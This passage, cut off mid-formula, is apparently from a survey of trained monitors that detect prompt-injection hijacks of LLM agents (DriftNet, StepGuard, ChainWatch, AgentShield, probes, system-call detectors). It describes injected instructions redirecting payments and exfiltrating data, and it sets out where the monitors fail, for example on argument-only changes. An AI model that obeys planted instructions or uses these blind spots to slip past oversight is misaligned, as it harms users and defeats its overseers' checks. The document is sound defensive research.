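DriftNet, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on this benchmark, converts each step into numbers in two ways. In the first, it joins the tool's name, the stated reasoning, the arguments and the observation into one text, which an existing language model turns into an embedding of 768 numbers. The language model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.

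DriftNet then adds four features that compare the call's arguments with the user's known contacts: whether the arguments contain an email address, whether any address is outside the contacts and their organisations, a scaled measure of such outside addresses, and whether there is an outside web link. In the loan example, the features are (0, 0, 0, 0) at the injection point, where the agent's own call is innocent, and (1, 1, 0.33, 0) at the hijacked step. An account number is neither an email address nor a link, so all four features would be zero for the payment to account 31, and the monitor would have to recognise that hijack from the embeddings alone.

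A small transformer, the kind of network that language models are built on, relates each step to all the others, so it can connect the new beneficiary in step 4 with the fake policy in step 3. It isn't given the user's request, so it has to infer the task from what the agent does and says. The network has two outputs, known as heads. The trajectory head averages the information from all the steps and gives ŷ, the probability that the trajectory is hijacked. The step head gives each step a probability for each of the four labels. The trained part has fewer than two million parameters, and TrajAD's language model has about 2,000 times as many.

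Both heads train on one loss, L = L_traj + L_step. For a single trajectory,

L_traj = −[1.27 y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

L_step = −Σₜ α(zₜ) log qₜ(zₜ) / Σₜ α(zₜ),

where y is 1 for a hijacked trajectory and 0 otherwise, zₜ is the correct label of step t, and qₜ(zₜ) is the probability the network gives to that label. The weights α are 0.08 for benign steps, 0.34 for hijacked steps, 0.76 for injection points and 2.81 for failed injections. Without them, the network could get a low loss by calling almost everything benign, since 73% of the steps are.

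Suppose the network gives the loan trajectory a hijack probability of 0.8 and assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to the correct labels for its four steps. The trajectory term is 1.27 × 0.223 = 0.28. The step term is 0.37, and the two benign steps contribute less than 4% of it. The total loss is 0.65, which further training can reduce mostly by improving the predictions for the whole trajectory, the injection point and the hijacked step.

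### DriftNet's results on new tasks

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on a task-disjoint split, so none of the 1,722 test trajectories shared a task template with the training data. They ran this test only once, after finishing all tuning. They compared DriftNet with a simple statistical classifier, a logistic regression that used six surface features such as the number of steps, suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

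| Test trajectories | Number | Flagged by surface classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet's F1 was 0.983, compared with 0.678 for the surface classifier, and it found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the hijacked trajectories. It flagged none of the 218 attacks that the agent had resisted, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. If these results held for the company with 10,000 sessions and 100 hijacks, DriftNet would catch about 98 hijacks and raise about 146 false alarms, for a precision of about 40%. That is far better than TrajAD would do, although the two monitors are designed to detect different things.

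The researchers attribute DriftNet's improvement over the surface classifier to processing the steps as a sequence. Their comparison can't establish this, because DriftNet also uses the text of every step and the surface classifier does not. Comparing DriftNet with a classifier that used the average of the same embeddings, which discards their order, would show how much the order contributes.

DriftNet missed 12 hijacks, of which 8 were delayed and 3 partial. It gave 11 of the 12 a hijack probability below 0.12, so lowering the threshold would recover few of them without adding false alarms. In 11 cases the harmful actions, such as freezing a card, involved no outside recipient. In 9 cases the observation labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so the generated data may be at fault.

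### What else DriftNet could have learned

Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that one model generated all the trajectories under a single set of instructions. They cannot rule out that DriftNet relies on that model's style, and they make no claims about real agents. Abbasi and colleagues did find that detectors trained on AgentDrift failed on other data.

The researchers also found a pattern in the data unrelated to the agents' behaviour. Every trajectory comes with a fictional user, an employer and a list of contacts. In four of the five domains, most of these identities appear in only one category of trajectory because of how the generation jobs ran in parallel. A simple lookup can therefore ignore what the agent did, find the same identity in the training data and predict its most common category there. The lookup was right about whether a trajectory was hijacked 86.1% of the time on the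 benchmark's original split and 86.9% of the time on the split used for DriftNet, where always guessing "not hijacked" would be right 55.0% of the time. DriftNet's four contact features don't identify the user, but its embeddings include names and addresses.

Identity is unlikely to explain the whole result. DriftNet classified 98.5% of the test trajectories correctly, well above the lookup's accuracy. The email domain is also a natural control, because all its categories share the same 47 identities. On the original split, the lookup was right on only 47.7% of email trajectories. DriftNet's F1 on email was 0.990, slightly higher than its overall score, so it must have used something other than identity.

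That something could be behaviour, but the benchmark has other regularities. Of the injected texts, 28.9% contain an address in the same fake domain. The injection point is almost always the third step in full hijacks and the second step in the other two kinds. Across the whole benchmark, a monitor that recognised only the kind of hijack could identify the right step about 95% of the time without reading the observation, so the 98.7% figure for exact injection points is much less impressive than it looks.

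The instructions may also partly explain the perfect result on resisted attacks. They required the agent to explain each refusal in two or three sentences, with a specific reason. These explanations average 54 words, while the agent's stated reasoning is usually a single short sentence. DriftNet reads the reasoning, so it could recognise a refusal from the agent's explanation. Resisted attacks would be harder to recognise if the agent silently ignored the planted text.

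Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend controlling for identity by either replacing names and addresses with placeholders or keeping every identity in the test set out of the training set. They left both controls for future work on DriftNet. Neither control would remove the regularities in the position of the injection or the wording of refusals.

### Pairing safe and unsafe actions

Another way to limit shortcuts is to make the safe and unsafe examples as similar as possible. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates trajectories in groups of four. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action at a chosen step of a simulated task. The second and third are the same as the first until that step, but in the second the agent refuses the risky action, and in the third it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task.

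The first three trajectories share the same early steps, so the monitor can't use those steps to tell them apart. The same generator wrote the safe endings and the unsafe one, which avoids the contrast in TrajBench between original and regenerated text. The harmless task makes the monitor less likely to treat certain tools as dangerous in themselves. Including such tasks in training raised F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark of individual actions.

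StepGuard is a language model with four billion parameters that checks each action before it runs. Zheng and colleagues first trained it on about 3,000 written examples. It then judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked a great deal of legitimate work. To correct this, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same case and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer gets a reward of

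r = 0.5 × [verdict correct] + 0.5 × [verdict and risk category both correct],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. An answer with the right verdict and the wrong category earns 0.5. The method then compares each answer with the others for the same case by computing A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of A are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the first answer, discourages the last and leaves the other two alone.

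The researchers multiply A by two weights. One is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. The other is larger for the class on which the model is currently less accurate. For example, if the model is blocking too many safe actions, mistakes on safe cases count for more.

| Training | Safe cases judged correctly | Unsafe cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
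| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the two weights | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The weights reduced false alarms but increased missed attacks. The final model still wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe cases, although ordinary sessions may be easier to judge than those in a safety benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to protect working agents on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another benchmark of prompt injection, attack success fell by 77.3% on average and the share of normal tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

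Zheng and colleagues also tested the monitor on types of attack missing from its training data. ATBench sorts risks by source into eight categories. The researchers trained one version of StepGuard on only two of them, malicious user requests and indirect prompt injection, and tested it on the other six.

| Monitor | Accuracy on the six sources | F1 on the six sources |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.6% | 35.6% |
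| Trained on the other two sources | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Trained on all eight sources | 76.8% | 80.7% |

Training on the six missing sources added only about two points of accuracy. This is good evidence that some of what a monitor learns about unsafe actions carries over to new types of risk. But the generator sampled its tools and risk types using ATBench's own scheme, so the test probably contained tools and situations similar to those in the training data. The monitor's accuracy was also only about 75%.

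### Modelling the stages of an attack

Labels can also describe how far an attack has progressed. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) divides attacks into six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending data out). Its monitor would sit between an agent and its tools and summarise each call in 20 features, such as the kind of action, the sensitivity of the arguments and whether data crosses from one server to another.

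The stage itself is hidden, so the design uses a hidden Markov model to infer it. The joint probability of stages z₁ to zₘ and observed features v₁ to vₘ is

P(z, v) = π(z₁) B(v₁ | z₁) × Πₜ₌₂ᵐ A(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) B(vₜ | zₜ),

where π gives the probability of starting in each stage, A the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and B the probability of seeing certain features in a given stage. The most likely stages are those that make this product largest.

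Suppose an agent sends an email whose features have a probability of 0.3 in the exfiltration stage and 0.2 in the trust-building stage. If the previous call belonged to the escalation stage, the model might assign a probability of 0.3 to moving to exfiltration and 0.05 to returning to trust building. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the email's features gives 0.09 for exfiltration and 0.01 for trust building, so exfiltration is the better explanation. If the previous call belonged to trust building, the probabilities of moving to exfiltration and staying in trust building might be 0.01 and 0.6. The products are then 0.003 and 0.12, so the same email looks harmless.

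The monitor then applies five rules to the stages of the last ten calls. One raises a warning when the stage jumps by two or more, and another blocks a call that would send out data the agent has just read. In a bank fraud, for example, the calls get_balance, list_payees, add_payee and transfer_funds receive stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The third call would trigger a warning and the monitor would block the fourth. A customer paying someone for the first time would produce the same four calls.

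ChainWatch is a design without a trained model or measured results. Narayan and colleagues trace five known attacks through it on paper, using feature values they assigned themselves. They explain that training would require labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack, and that no existing benchmark provides them. Such data may also expose two problems with the design. All six states are stages of an attack, so the model must assign every normal session to some part of an attack. The design also treats jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, but two of the five examples contain a jump of three. A model with those probabilities would tend to infer a smoother path, so the rules would not detect the jump.

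### Using decoy tools to produce labels

Setting traps for running agents is one way to collect labelled examples of hijacks. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools to an agent's tool list, with names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, which only return an error. No legitimate task needs these tools, so a call to one marks the run as hijacked without anyone reading it. The system also plants false passwords and checks arguments against lists of approved values, such as known account numbers.

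Rassul and Rashid used the runs that triggered traps to train a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its inputs were 30 features of the agent's behaviour, including how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before writing or sending anything. In tests on AgentDojo, the classifier had an F1 of 0.996 and raised no false alarms on 525 normal runs. F1 was 0.990 when they trained it on runs of OpenAI's models and tested it on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.997 when they trained it on attacks in English and tested it on attacks in Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. These last two tests changed the agent's model or the language of the attack, but kept the same benchmark and traps.

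These scores cover only hijacks that triggered a trap, and agents seldom used the fake tools. In the main tests, each model faced 512 attacks. Agents called the fake tools 59 times with GPT-5-mini, 15 times with GPT-4o-mini, 8 times with DeepSeek-V3 and never with Llama 3.3. If only these calls counted as labels, the test on new models would contain very few hijacks. The number of tools used is also one of the features, and a call to a fake tool increases it, so the classifier may partly be detecting the trap. Deleting the fake call from each record before computing the features would test this.

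The traps themselves caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini, and few attackers who adapted to the traps escaped them. But the GPT-5-mini count is hard to reconcile with another experiment, which had the same number of runs and found no successful attacks on that model.

Attacks that use only approved tools and values do not trigger any trap. A check against the supplier register would catch the payment to account 31. But if planted instructions made the agent email confidential prices to another approved supplier, it would not trigger a trap. An operator who treated every run without a trap call as normal would then train the classifier to classify that theft as normal.

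## Comparisons of the records a monitor can read

Labelled attacks help only if the monitor's input contains something that distinguishes them from normal work. If planted instructions make the invoice agent email confidential prices to an approved supplier, a log of tool names shows an ordinary use of the mail tool, but a log that also includes the tool's arguments shows the prices. Operators can choose among four kinds of record, which differ in the access they need.

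| Record | Access needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and metadata, such as the length of a result | A log from the agent framework or tool gateway | What the agent asked for and what came back |
| Arguments and returned text | The same log with its content, which may include personal data | Anything a tool did that is missing from its result |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads | The model's internals, so usually an open model that the operator runs | What a tool did after the call |
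| System calls | Control of the machine or container where the tools run | The meaning of the text, and what happens on a remote service |

### Metadata compared with content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, by Sultan Zavrak, compares the first two kinds of record. In an earlier version, Zavrak named the detector MCPShield after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An unrelated defence is also named MCPShield.

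Zavrak used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, one of the benchmarks on which Advani tested Trajectory Guard. In the attacked sessions, an attacker changed a tool's arguments, its results or both. The metadata for each call included only the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments, a number computed from them that carries no meaning. The content was an embedding of the arguments and an embedding of the result.

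The monitors were trained on labelled sessions and tested on tasks that did not appear in the training data. Some were graph neural networks. In their graphs, calls are linked if they follow each other or share data, and the network updates each call's representation using those of its neighbours. Other monitors received only the mean and maximum of each embedding value across the session, which discards the order of the calls.

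| Input | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 |
| Content | Best graph network | 0.917 |
| Content | Neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content | Random forest | 0.974 |
| Content | XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees | 0.975 |

Content made a much larger difference than the graph. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what passes through a tool, not which tool is chosen, so metadata contains few traces of them. However, Zavrak doesn't report results for decision trees trained on metadata, so a better classifier might detect more of the attacks from metadata than the graph network did. Results were also strong without the order of the steps, which makes it less certain that DriftNet performs well because it processes step embeddings as a sequence.

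Another reason the content score may be too high is that every attacked session came from a single language model, glm-4-flash, whereas the normal sessions came from eight. A monitor could therefore learn to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but the content still might. There were too few normal sessions from glm-4-flash to test the monitor on that model alone.

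Recall also depended on what the attacker changed. In one run of the best graph network, recall was 87% when both arguments and results had changed, 82% when only results had, and 37% when only arguments had. The last group had just 57 sessions, but it most resembles the payment to account 31. Replacing one file path or identifier changes an embedding very little. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no content-based monitor had an AUROC above 0.784.

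### How random splits inflate the score

Zavrak also trained one type of graph network on a random split, so sessions on the same task could appear in both training and test data. AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content.

A monitor can gain this much by recognising tasks. Suppose 90 of 100 sessions on one task are attacks, compared with 50 of 100 on another. A monitor that identifies the task from its tools and always scores the first task higher has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it can't distinguish attacks from normal sessions within either task. The hash may also help by letting the monitor recognise arguments from training, but neither kind of recognition is useful on a new task.

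The random split alone would therefore have made metadata look like an adequate and more private alternative to content. The task-disjoint result is the relevant one for an operator whose agent will receive new kinds of request.

### What system calls add

A transcript can show that a tool read a file and returned its text, but not that the tool also copied the user's passwords to a hidden log. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much system calls help with such cases. They ran an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container (an isolated environment on a computer). They saved each session's system calls, transcript and the tools' descriptions of themselves.

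The attacks reached the agent through tampered tools, files, web pages, stored memories, retrieved documents or the user's own request. The researchers sorted them into 12 types by the traces they leave. They counted a session as an attack only if the expected effect appeared in the records, which left 1,358 attacks. They counted another 1,002 sessions, in which the agent never used the tampered item, as negatives.

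The next table gives the average AUROC of ten detectors for five of the types. All the types also appeared in training.

| Attack type | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Falsifying an audit log (11 cases) | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
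| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

System calls helped most when a tool took actions hidden from the agent. On their own, they fell furthest behind the transcript and tool descriptions on planted references, which affect only text. Adding system calls to the transcript and tool descriptions improved results for all 12 types, though by only 0.003 for one.

To test on novel attacks, King and colleagues grouped the attack types into seven families and removed one family at a time from training, along with normal sessions from the same tools.

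| Detector, tested on unseen families | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a network pretrained on tables of data | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B as an LLM judge, given examples | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Seven of the ten detectors did best with both records. Llama did much worse with the transcript added, so extra input can also keep a monitor from using a useful signal. Training also mattered. Falco, a standard set of rules for spotting suspicious system calls on servers, had an AUROC of only 0.572.

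Two features of the design favour system calls. First, XGBoost and TabPFN received 29 measures of the transcript, such as the number of calls and the average length of the arguments, instead of its text. These measures are closer to Zavrak's metadata than to content. The language models read the text and still scored higher with system calls. Second, for 70 of the 141 attack designs, the researchers used system calls alone to judge whether the attack worked, so the labels and that input share a source. They therefore rescored 239 attacks that left evidence in the transcript or tool descriptions. System calls remained the better single input for the fine-tuned language models and the pretrained table models on unseen families.

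Many attacks produced normal-looking counts of system calls. The median session started seven programs whether or not it contained an attack. At the 99th percentile, normal sessions started 63 programs and sessions with attacks started 23,453, so a monitor based on counts will more easily find an attack that starts thousands of programs than one that starts only a few. The payment to account 31 would produce the same connection to the bank as any other payment.

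System calls also reflect the software that runs the agent. When the researchers switched to a different model and framework, TabPFN's AUROC with both records was only 0.662, while XGBoost still scored 0.842. They traced TabPFN's failure to a count of temporary files, which the original framework always created and the new one often didn't. Some attacks escape both records by design, such as a tool that returns false information or a signal hidden in the timing of calls.

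### Exposure and commitment

Activations might reveal an attack before the agent makes a harmful call, but they may show only that the agent has read planted instructions. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) separates exposure, where injected text is in the agent's context, from commitment, where the agent goes on to make the unsafe call. In the invoice example, an agent that reads the small print and still pays account 88 is exposed but not committed.

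The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on office tasks from AgentDojo. Of 280 cases, 40 contained no attack, 99 contained an attack that the model resisted, and 141 led to an unsafe tool call. Each case had three steps, and the tool call came at the third. Sinha trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, and compared them with classifiers that used the visible text and with a tool policy, which checks the proposed tool against a list of unsafe ones.

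| Monitor | AUROC for exposure | AUROC for commitment, before the call |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.853 |
| Text classifier based on word frequencies | 0.790 | 0.855 |
| Qwen asked to predict its own behaviour | 0.985 | 0.615 |
| Tool policy | 0.500 (in a separate replay test) | No signal until the call, then 1.000 |

Activations revealed exposure better than text did, although another text classifier reached 0.908. They were no better than a good text classifier at revealing commitment. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, the averages were 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for text. Asking the model worked well for finding injections but poorly for predicting whether it would obey them. The tool policy scored perfectly once the call was visible because the same list of unsafe tools defined the label.

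The commitment scores of 0.853 and 0.855 came from training only on exposed cases, with obeyed attacks as positives and resisted ones as negatives. A more common approach is to label unsafe cases as positive and everything else as negative. With these mixed labels, a similar probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for exposure but only 0.672 for commitment. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the call, along with all 99 resisted attacks and 18 of the 40 clean cases.

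Training on mixed labels can produce an exposure detector, because every positive case contains injected text and some negatives do not. A monitor can lower its training error by learning to recognise that text, which is easier than predicting the agent's decision. A monitor that detects exposure perfectly but cannot detect commitment would rank an unsafe case above each of the 40 clean negatives and tie it with each of the 99 resisted attacks. Counting ties as half, its AUROC on the mixed test would be (40 + 49.5)/139, or 0.64. With 9,900 clean cases instead of 40, the same monitor would score 0.995. Adding ordinary traffic to a test therefore makes it easier to mistake an exposure detector for a monitor that predicts hijacks.

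The signal a probe learns depends on the model and the mix of cases. With Mistral-7B, where 313 of 353 negatives were resisted attacks, a probe trained on mixed labels predicted commitment with an AUROC of 0.835 but typically scored exposed cases lower than unexposed ones, with an AUROC of 0.282 for exposure. With OLMo-2-7B, a probe trained on mixed labels predicted both commitment and exposure. Probes trained only on exposed cases predicted commitment on all three models.

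None of these monitors is accurate enough to block calls by itself. To catch 90% of unsafe cases on Qwen, the probe would also flag 34% of resisted attacks, and the text classifier 39%. On four attack templates with wording missing from training, the best probe's score fell to 0.572. A simpler probe that compares activations with the average for each class scored 0.756, and the text classifier scored 0.794. These tests included only 33 unsafe calls.

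Sinha counted a case as unsafe only if the agent called a tool associated with the attacker's goal. The experiment therefore does not cover a hijack that changes the arguments of a tool the task already needs, such as the payment to account 31. The tool policy would also miss this kind of hijack.

### What injection probes learn from the conversation

Even an exposure probe may be detecting something other than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes that screen each tool output and send suspicious outputs to a slower second check. Researchers usually test such probes on attacked runs, using moments when the agent has just read an injection as positives and other moments in the same runs as negatives. The positives and negatives therefore also differ in where they fall in the conversation and in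 how much text the agent has just read.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. It had no access to the model or the text, but its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 across six open models in AgentDojo, almost as high as that of the probes. Kale and Vishwanath then built test cases that have the same position as the attack but differ in what the agent has read. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold, on new user tasks in applications from the probes' training data.

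| What the agent has just read | Correct response | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's request as plain text | Alarm | 98% | 96% |
| The same tool output without the injection | No alarm | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No alarm | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | No alarm | 90% | 33% |

The standard probe had learned something about injections, because it ranked attacks above their clean twins (the same moments without the injection) with an AUROC of 0.87. But it also reacted to the injection's position and formatting. The improved probe, trained on clean runs of the same tasks, harmless notices in the attack's format, and plain-text attacks, had an AUROC of 0.98 against clean twins. Clean twins mainly removed the position shortcut, and harmless notices mainly removed the formatting shortcut,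 so the training data needed both.

If 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check at the default threshold, and the improved probe would send about 74,000. When the researchers used a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs from the training applications, both probes sent similar numbers to the second check. At that threshold, the standard probe flagged 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe flagged 95%. Most of that gain came from a different classifier, which flagged 91% when trained on the original data.

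In new applications, the improved probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, but its detection of plain-text attacks fell to 58%, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With the threshold from the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 80%. With a threshold from the new application's own normal traffic, the improved probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%.

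With the same training cases, a simple text filter's false alarm rate on harmless notices fell from 81% to 4% in familiar applications. In new applications, the filter caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on local traffic but only 38% with the old threshold, so an operator without local data would have done better with the activation probe. Both methods may have benefited from AgentDojo's reuse of the same attacker account throughout an application. The tests on familiar applications can't distinguish recognition of that account from recognition of the attack.

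### Choosing a record for the failure

The AUROC figures from these studies measure performance on different tasks, so they don't form a ranking. Zavrak's 0.975 is for detecting whether an attacker altered a session, King and colleagues' 0.922 is for detecting unseen attack families, and Sinha's 0.853 is for predicting whether an exposed agent will obey. The studies do show which records contain evidence of which failures.

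Tool names may be enough to catch an agent that repeats the same look-up or adds an export tool to a payment task, because the sequence of tools changes. The operator needs system calls to catch a tampered tool that steals credentials while returning a normal result. If the attack consists of misleading text, a monitor needs the text or the activations it produces. Activations are particularly useful for detecting that the agent has read such text, but visible text may predict whether the agent will obey as well as activations do, and it doesn't require access to the model.

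The payment to account 31 is still hard for all of the monitors to detect, since even the content monitor missed most attacks that changed only arguments. A fixed check against the supplier register would catch it, provided the operator knows in advance which values have to match.

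## Tests with rare attacks, unseen tools and new benchmarks

A fixed check against a supplier register catches only the mismatches its author anticipated. Operators use learned monitors to catch attacks that nobody has described, so test results are useful to them only if the results also hold on unfamiliar data. Data can be unfamiliar in several ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest for a monitor.

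| What is new in the test | What a good result shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The monitor has not just memorised individual runs | It recognises tasks it saw in training |
| User task | It does not need to have seen the task | The tools and attacks are familiar |
| Attack type | Learning about some attacks helps with others | The same method produced all the examples |
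| Tool | It can judge calls to tools missing from its training data | The kind of work is familiar |
| Domain, such as banking or medicine | It works for another kind of agent | The data have the same generator and labels |
| Benchmark | It does not depend on one research team's data | The attackers ignored the monitor |
| Attacker who adapts | It withstands the evasion attempts in the test | More skilled attackers might still succeed |

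The order is approximate because one test often combines several kinds of novelty. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet on unfamiliar types of attack and changed the source of the data in the same test. They argue that Skynet can detect zero-day attacks, which nobody has seen before, because it trains only on benign runs.

### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trajectory monitors, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, TrajAD and DriftNet. In test sets with both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. At 86%, a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.86. None of the evaluations varied this share to test how monitors perform when attacks are rarer.

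Six of the eleven had no test on a second benchmark or data source, and the other five had only a partial one. Only Dang's evaluation of Praetor included attackers who adapted to the monitor. The audit relied on targeted searches up to September 2026, so it may have missed some work.

The researchers then ran most of the missing tests on six monitors of their own choosing.

| Monitor | What it reads | How it scores a trajectory |
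|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of results, but no tool names | Logistic regression |
| Tool-count model | The same features and the number of calls to each known tool | Logistic regression |
| Sequence model | The same features and the order of the tools | GRU |
| Step-embedding model | Tool names, arguments and results | Small transformer rebuilt from DriftNet's published design |
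| Word model | All the text in every step | Logistic regression on word frequencies |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request, tool names and arguments, but no results | LLM judge with a published prompt |

They trained the first five monitors on 8,775 trajectories from AgentDrift. The standard test set had 831 hijacks, 600 ordinary trajectories and 225 hard negatives. For each trained monitor, they used the threshold that flags 80% of training attacks and never adjusted it using test data. An operator can't tune a threshold on future attacks either.

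### High AUROC, mostly false alarms

The tool-count model had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the hijacks and flagged 19.2% of the negatives. In 1,000 sessions with an attack rate of 2%, it would raise about 15 true alarms and 188 false ones, a precision of 0.076.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
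| Tool-count model | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with an open model | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 of 825 | 1.000 (at least 0.771) |

AUROC conceals the problem because it compares random pairs of one attack and one normal trajectory, however rare attacks are in practice. A measure that takes account of rarity is average precision at a stated attack rate π:

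AP(π) = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ(π).

The sum runs over the thresholds from strictest to loosest, Rₖ is the recall at the k-th threshold, and the precision comes from the usual formula with π as the attack rate. Take the earlier example with attack scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and normal scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 catches one attack with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.4 catches both but also flags a third of the normal trajectories. If half of all sessions are attacks, precision at these thresholds is 1 and 0.75, so average precision is 0.875. If 2% are attacks, precision at the looser threshold falls to 0.058 and average precision to 0.53. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases.

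The tool-count model had an average precision of 0.523 at an attack rate of 10% and 0.232 at 2%. Random scores would give about 0.02 at the lower rate, so the model's scores are informative, but not enough to produce a manageable list of alarms.

Precision also depended on the mix of normal trajectories. The tool-count model flagged 11.8% of ordinary trajectories and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are unusual but legitimate work such as refunds. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all the negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. Precision could therefore differ up to threefold between two companies with the same monitor and attack rate, because one has more of this unusual work.

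Later tests on other data suggest that the word model and the step-embedding model, which had an AUROC of 0.998, had mostly learned how AgentDrift was written rather than how to detect anomalies.

### New users and tasks

In AgentDrift, fictional users' identities are linked to attacks, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain left open whether monitors exploit this link. Abbasi and colleagues re-split the data so that no identity appeared in both the training and test sets. They found no distinguishable drop in AUROC in 25 comparisons across five splits, so these monitors apparently gained little from the link.

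Testing on 35 new tasks made no distinguishable difference either. In Zavrak's study, by contrast, a metadata monitor did much worse on new tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that all 50 tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same 20 or so tools, so a new task doesn't introduce new tools.

### What happens when tools are unfamiliar

Tool coverage, the share of test calls whose tool occurred in the training data, is

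κ = calls to known tools / all calls.

If an agent makes 200 calls and 90 go to tools its operator has just added, coverage is 110/200, or 55%. The researchers hid a random share of the tool names in the test data to lower coverage without changing anything else.

| Monitor | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
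| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Tool-count model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |

When every tool was known, the sequence model performed best, followed by the tool-count model and then the behaviour model. When no tools were known, the order reversed. At 77.5% coverage the tool-count model still outperformed the behaviour model, by 0.853 to 0.830, but at 48.3% the two were about equal. The sequence model also lost its lead over the tool-count model between these two levels. An operator who relied on the standard test would have chosen the sequence model, the worst of the three when all the tools were new.

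The cause was inputs that the monitors had never met in training. The tool-count model computes

g(τ) = w_A · z_A + w_B · z_B + b,

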